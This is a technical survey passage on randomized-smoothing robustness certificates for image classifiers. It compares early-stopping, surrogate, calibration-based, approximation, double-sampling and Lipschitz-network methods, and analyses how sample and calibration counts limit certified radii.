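Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, test an input in up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. They stop at the first stage that either certifies the radius or shows that it cannot be certified. Each stage is allowed a failure probability of α/4, so the total stays within α. Voráček instead updates a confidence interval as the votes come in and stops as soon as the interval lies entirely above or below the required p_A. He compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.

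| Radius | Required p_A | Average samples, Horváth and colleagues | Average samples, Voráček |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 0.89 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

Part of the difference comes from the fixed stage sizes. An input still undecided after 100 samples goes on to 1,000, even if 200 would have been enough. Voráček adds that dividing α evenly weakens the early stages.

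All three radii are far below 3.81σ, the limit for 100,000 samples. Near the limit, early stopping saves samples only on inputs that fail. Suppose a user wants to certify 4σ, which takes 218,000 unanimous votes. An input that passes needs all 218,000 samples, but the run can stop at the first dissenting vote because rejecting an input can't produce a false certificate. With p_A = 0.99, that vote comes after 100 samples on average.

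Early stopping also does not help measure p_A precisely. Voráček's methods took almost 200,000 samples per image on average to narrow the interval to a width of 0.01. An ordinary interval with a fixed sample size needs about 108,000 for the same width, even in the worst case, p_A = 0.5.

### The price of stopping at any time

An interval that stays valid whenever the user looks at it has to be wider than one computed once. Voráček's best-performing method derives such an interval from a betting game. For each candidate value p, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and divides all of it between a bet that the next vote is for the top label and a bet that it is for another label. A correct bet on the top label pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet on another label pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake.

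If p is the true probability, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The method can therefore rule out p once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 coins at α = 0.001. The gambler can use the same betting strategy for every p. After H of t votes have gone to the top label, the gambler bets a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) of their wealth on that label.

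When all votes agree, these shares are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on. The product of the first n of them is close to 1/√(πn), so the gambler's wealth is

p⁻ⁿ / √(πn).

Setting this equal to 1/α gives a lower bound of

(α/√(πn))^(1/n).

The betting method's bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound with α divided by √(πn), which is about 560 when n = 100,000. The bound is then about 1 − 13.2/n instead of 1 − 6.9/n, and the largest certified radius is 3.65σ instead of 3.81σ. A single test planned in advance would reach 3.65σ with 52,000 samples. The betting method needs about 197,000 samples to reach 3.81σ.

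No stopping rule can give a lower bound above α^(1/n) after n unanimous votes. A bound that is valid at every sample size is also valid at n, so the fixed-sample proof applies to it. A gambler who staked everything on the top label would have a wealth of p⁻ⁿ after those votes and recover α^(1/n) exactly, but would lose everything at the first vote for another label.

Letting a test stop at a few planned points lowers the limit much less than letting it stop anywhere. The last stage of Horváth and colleagues' method uses α/4 and 120,000 samples, which gives a limit of 3.81σ, the same as a single test with 100,000 samples.

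### Learning the vote shares in advance

*RRISE* does most of its sampling before the input arrives.

1. For each training image, run f on 10,000 noisy copies and store the share of votes for each label.
2. Train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image in one pass. The surrogate is a copy of f, and training changes only its last layer.
3. On a separate set of images, compare the surrogate's top probability q with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from real votes. Choose an offset δ that covers the difference for most of these images.

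A new image needs one pass through the surrogate, and its certified radius is σ Φ⁻¹(q − δ). The third step is a form of conformal calibration. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, q − δ exceeds the true p_A no more often than the user allowed.

The offset creates a limit of its own. A probability q cannot be above 1, so no image can get a radius larger than

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

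The next table gives this limit for the offsets that *RRISE* reports. The main results use a failure rate of 0.25, so one radius in four may be too large.

| Allowed failure rate | δ, CIFAR-10 | Limit | δ, CIFAR-100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.05σ | 0.16 | 0.99σ |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.08σ | 0.44 | 0.15σ |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.77σ | 0.57 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.25σ | 0.76 | none |

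At the same failure rates, ordinary smoothing matches these limits on CIFAR-10 with only 69 unanimous votes when the failure rate is 0.25 and only ten when it is 0.01.

A better surrogate would lower δ, but the number of samples used in calibration would still limit the radius. Suppose the surrogate predicted p_A perfectly and f gave each calibration image the same label under every noise sample. With 10,000 votes per image, the lower bound would be 0.99931, so δ would be 0.00069 and the limit would be 3.20σ, the same as the sampling limit for 10,000 samples.

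The main result is a certified accuracy of 70.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.9% for smoothing with 10,000 votes per image. These figures seem to leave out the offset. On CIFAR-100, the reported certified accuracy is 33.9% at all four failure rates, but no image could be certified when δ is 0.57 or 0.76, because q − δ cannot then exceed one half. The certified-accuracy column probably shows the percentage of images the surrogate labels correctly. For CIFAR-10 at a failure rate of 0.25, the offset is small, so the true figure may be close to the reported one.

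The guarantee is also only that the smoothed classifier g keeps its label near the clean image. The deployed system returns the label of the surrogate, an ordinary unsmoothed network, so an attacker could find a nearby image that changes the surrogate's label but not g's.

Storing the vote shares for CIFAR-10 takes 500 million passes, so the method uses fewer total passes than running 10,000 per image only after about 50,000 images. It uses fewer than early-stopping methods only after about 200,000 images.

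### Approving an input with one noisy copy

Zargarbashi and colleagues call their method ProxC, for proxy certificate. The user first chooses a radius r and the rate of false approvals to tolerate, which is 5% in most of the tests. A false approval occurs when the system approves an input even though an attack has changed its label.

To calibrate the method, the developer runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled images. Images that pass cannot lead to a false approval, because no attack within r changes their label. For each of the others, the developer adds noise once and records the score that f gives to the predicted label. The developer then sets the approval threshold just high enough that few of these scores exceed it.

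How few depends on the attacker, who can move an input by r to raise its chance of approval. That chance is itself an average over Gaussian noise, so the reasoning behind the radius theorem limits how fast it can grow. To keep false approvals below 5% under attack, the rate on clean images must stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

which is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

In use, the system chooses the label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies, then runs f on one more copy. It approves the label if the score is above the threshold. The table shows the share of ImageNet images certified or approved at σ = 0.5, whether or not the label is correct.

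| Radius | Full certificate (50 + 1,950 passes) | ProxC (50 + 1 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 0% |

However, the smallest of these radii needs far fewer than 1,950 passes. A radius of 0.14 is 0.28σ and requires a p_A above 0.61, which CERTIFY can prove at α = 0.001 if 42 of 50 votes agree. Interpolating between the full certificate's results at different radii suggests that about 57% of the images would pass. Ordinary smoothing with 100 passes would then certify about as many images as ProxC does with 51, and its guarantee would hold for each input.

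The zero at radius 0.75 comes from a limit much like the sampling limit. With m calibration images, the lowest false-approval rate the method can establish is 1/(m + 1), even if it sees no false approvals at all. The permitted rate on clean images falls along the Gaussian tail as r grows, so the largest possible radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − Φ⁻¹(1/(m + 1))).

This is 1.23σ for 500 calibration images and 2.62σ for 100,000. The number of calibration images now limits the radius as the number of votes did before, and increasing it raises the limit just as slowly.

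A variant uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate the approval rates more precisely. With a larger model, this raised the share approved at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%. It also approved 38.9% at radius 0.75, where the basic version approves none. The variant requires about eight million passes, but only once, and each new input still needs only 51.

### What does a guarantee on average leave out?

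CERTIFY's α bounds the chance of error on every input, including unusual ones that an attacker chose. The calibrated methods control only the average error rate over inputs from a particular source, so errors can concentrate on some types of input. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that about 12% of approved cat and deer images lacked a full certificate, compared with 4% of approved ship images.

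The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the system approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where this is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. In the second use, the full certificate runs only on inputs that ProxC doesn't approve. This takes an average of 829 passes instead of 2,000 at radius 0.14, but ProxC's approvals still have only the average guarantee.

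Both calibrated methods need new calibration data when the source of the inputs changes. ProxC accounts for attacks as long as the original clean image comes from the same source as the calibration data.

### Replacing the votes with an approximation

The method of Lin and colleagues samples from a calculated distribution instead of running the network on many noisy images. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses derivatives to estimate how noise would change the network's internal features. It treats the resulting label scores as Gaussian and converts them into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. It then draws from this distribution, counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to that count.

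These draws take almost no computation, so the sampling limit is no longer an obstacle. A billion draws would raise the limit on the certified radius to about 5.7σ. Lin and colleagues report that certification on small devices is up to 494 times as fast as with ordinary smoothing.

But the bound does not cover the approximation error, which can be large because the formula assumes the noise is small enough for the features to change linearly. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies at a distance of about 14 from the original. A network's features could be constant within distance 1 of the image and lead to a different label everywhere else. Almost every noisy copy would then get the other label, so g would return it. But the derivatives at the image would be zero, so the formula would give no effect for the noise and certify a label that g does not return.

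The example shows that Lin and colleagues' certificate cannot be valid for every network without a bound on the approximation error, although they describe it as valid and give a theoretical justification.

A simple way to check the method's certificates is to compare them with real votes. Lin and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method works on networks trained without noise, for which ordinary smoothing certifies few images. Ordinary smoothing fails on these networks because noise changes their labels, so p_A is low, and a valid lower bound can't exceed p_A. Wherever the new method certifies a radius well above what 100,000 real votes support, its certificate describes the approximation, not g.

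### Voting under a second kind of noise

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collects two sets of real votes, one under the usual noise and one under a second distribution, such as Gaussian noise with a smaller σ. The certificate then only has to hold for base classifiers consistent with both vote shares. The second vote share can rule out the linear classifier that is the worst case in the ordinary formula.

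The earlier example on the number line shows how much this can help. There, f returns −1 only between −0.613 and 0.613, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1 at x = 0 although the true radius is infinite. The label −1 has a probability of 46% under noise with σ = 1 and 95.9% with σ = 0.3. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the interval from −0.613 to 0.613 is the only region with both probabilities, so knowing them exactly determines f and proves that the radius is infinite.

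More samples of the first kind of noise cannot close that gap. The second kind adds information by showing whether the points that the classifier assigns to other classes are near the input or far from it.

When all n votes are unanimous, splitting them between the usual noise and weaker noise cannot raise the limit above σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The linear classifiers that rule out a larger radius under the usual noise can also produce unanimous votes under this split. They are at least as likely to do so as before, because a copy with less noise is even more likely to keep its label.

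*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also proves that the radius can grow with the square root of the input dimension if f gives the right label almost everywhere in the noisy region. We cannot establish that condition with enough certainty from votes alone, because a linear classifier whose boundary lies just beyond the limit would usually produce the same votes.

### Certifying without any samples

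LipNeXt, the network by Hu and colleagues, has no sampling limit because its certificate uses no random noise. The certificate relies on a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the network's output by at most Kd. Suppose the sign of a single output decides between two labels. If the output is 3 and K is 1, the label cannot change within distance 3. With more labels, the same method gives a radius for each other label, and the smallest is the certified radius.

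A constant classifier has a Lipschitz constant K of zero, so its certified radius is infinite. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noise samples could certify only a radius of 3.81σ for the same classifier.

Multiplying the bounds of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but in an ordinary network this product is usually so large that the certified radii are close to zero. Hu and colleagues therefore build the network from operations that preserve distances or shrink them. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so multiplying by them rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

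Ordinary training steps would stop the matrices from being orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by a very nearly orthogonal one, which they compute efficiently from the first few terms of a series. After each pass through the training data, they replace each updated matrix with the closest exactly orthogonal matrix.

The restriction also rules out some standard components. Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which take weighted sums. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image, so LipNeXt uses shifts. LipNeXt also omits attention, the main component of language models, because there is no simple way to control attention's Lipschitz bound.

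LipNeXt scales to between one and two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, the larger version has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14, compared with 40.3% for the smaller one and 35.0% for an earlier design from 2023. At radius 1, Hu and colleagues report gains of up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

Smoothing is still much more accurate than LipNeXt. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with 2,000 passes had a certified accuracy of 56.1% at radius 0.14, and ProxC reached 48.5% with its weaker guarantee. Even at the much larger radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49%, and Carlini and colleagues reached 71% with extra training data. LipNeXt, however, needs only one pass per image and has no failure probability.

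### Which models can use these methods?

| Method | Access to the model | What limits the radius after unanimous votes or full confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Betting (Voráček) | Labels only | Number of votes: 3.65σ for 100,000 |
| Surrogate (*RRISE*) | A copy that can be retrained | Calibration offset: σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) |
| ProxC (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | Labels and scores | Number of calibration images: 1.23σ for 500 |
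| Dirichlet draws (Lin and colleagues) | Weights and derivatives | Number of draws, but without a guarantee for g |
| Double sampling | Labels only | Number of votes: at most 3.81σ for 100,000 |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | A network built and trained for the purpose | The network's own margin between labels |

A company that uses a closed model through an API can use early stopping or double sampling, because both need only the labels the model returns. ProxC also needs a score for the label, which some APIs do not provide. The surrogate and the Dirichlet method require access to the model itself.

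LipNeXt is the only one of these methods whose guarantee is deterministic and not limited by samples or calibration, but using it means replacing a trained image classifier with a new network. None of these methods offers a comparable replacement for attention-based language models, so certificates for those models still depend on sampled votes.
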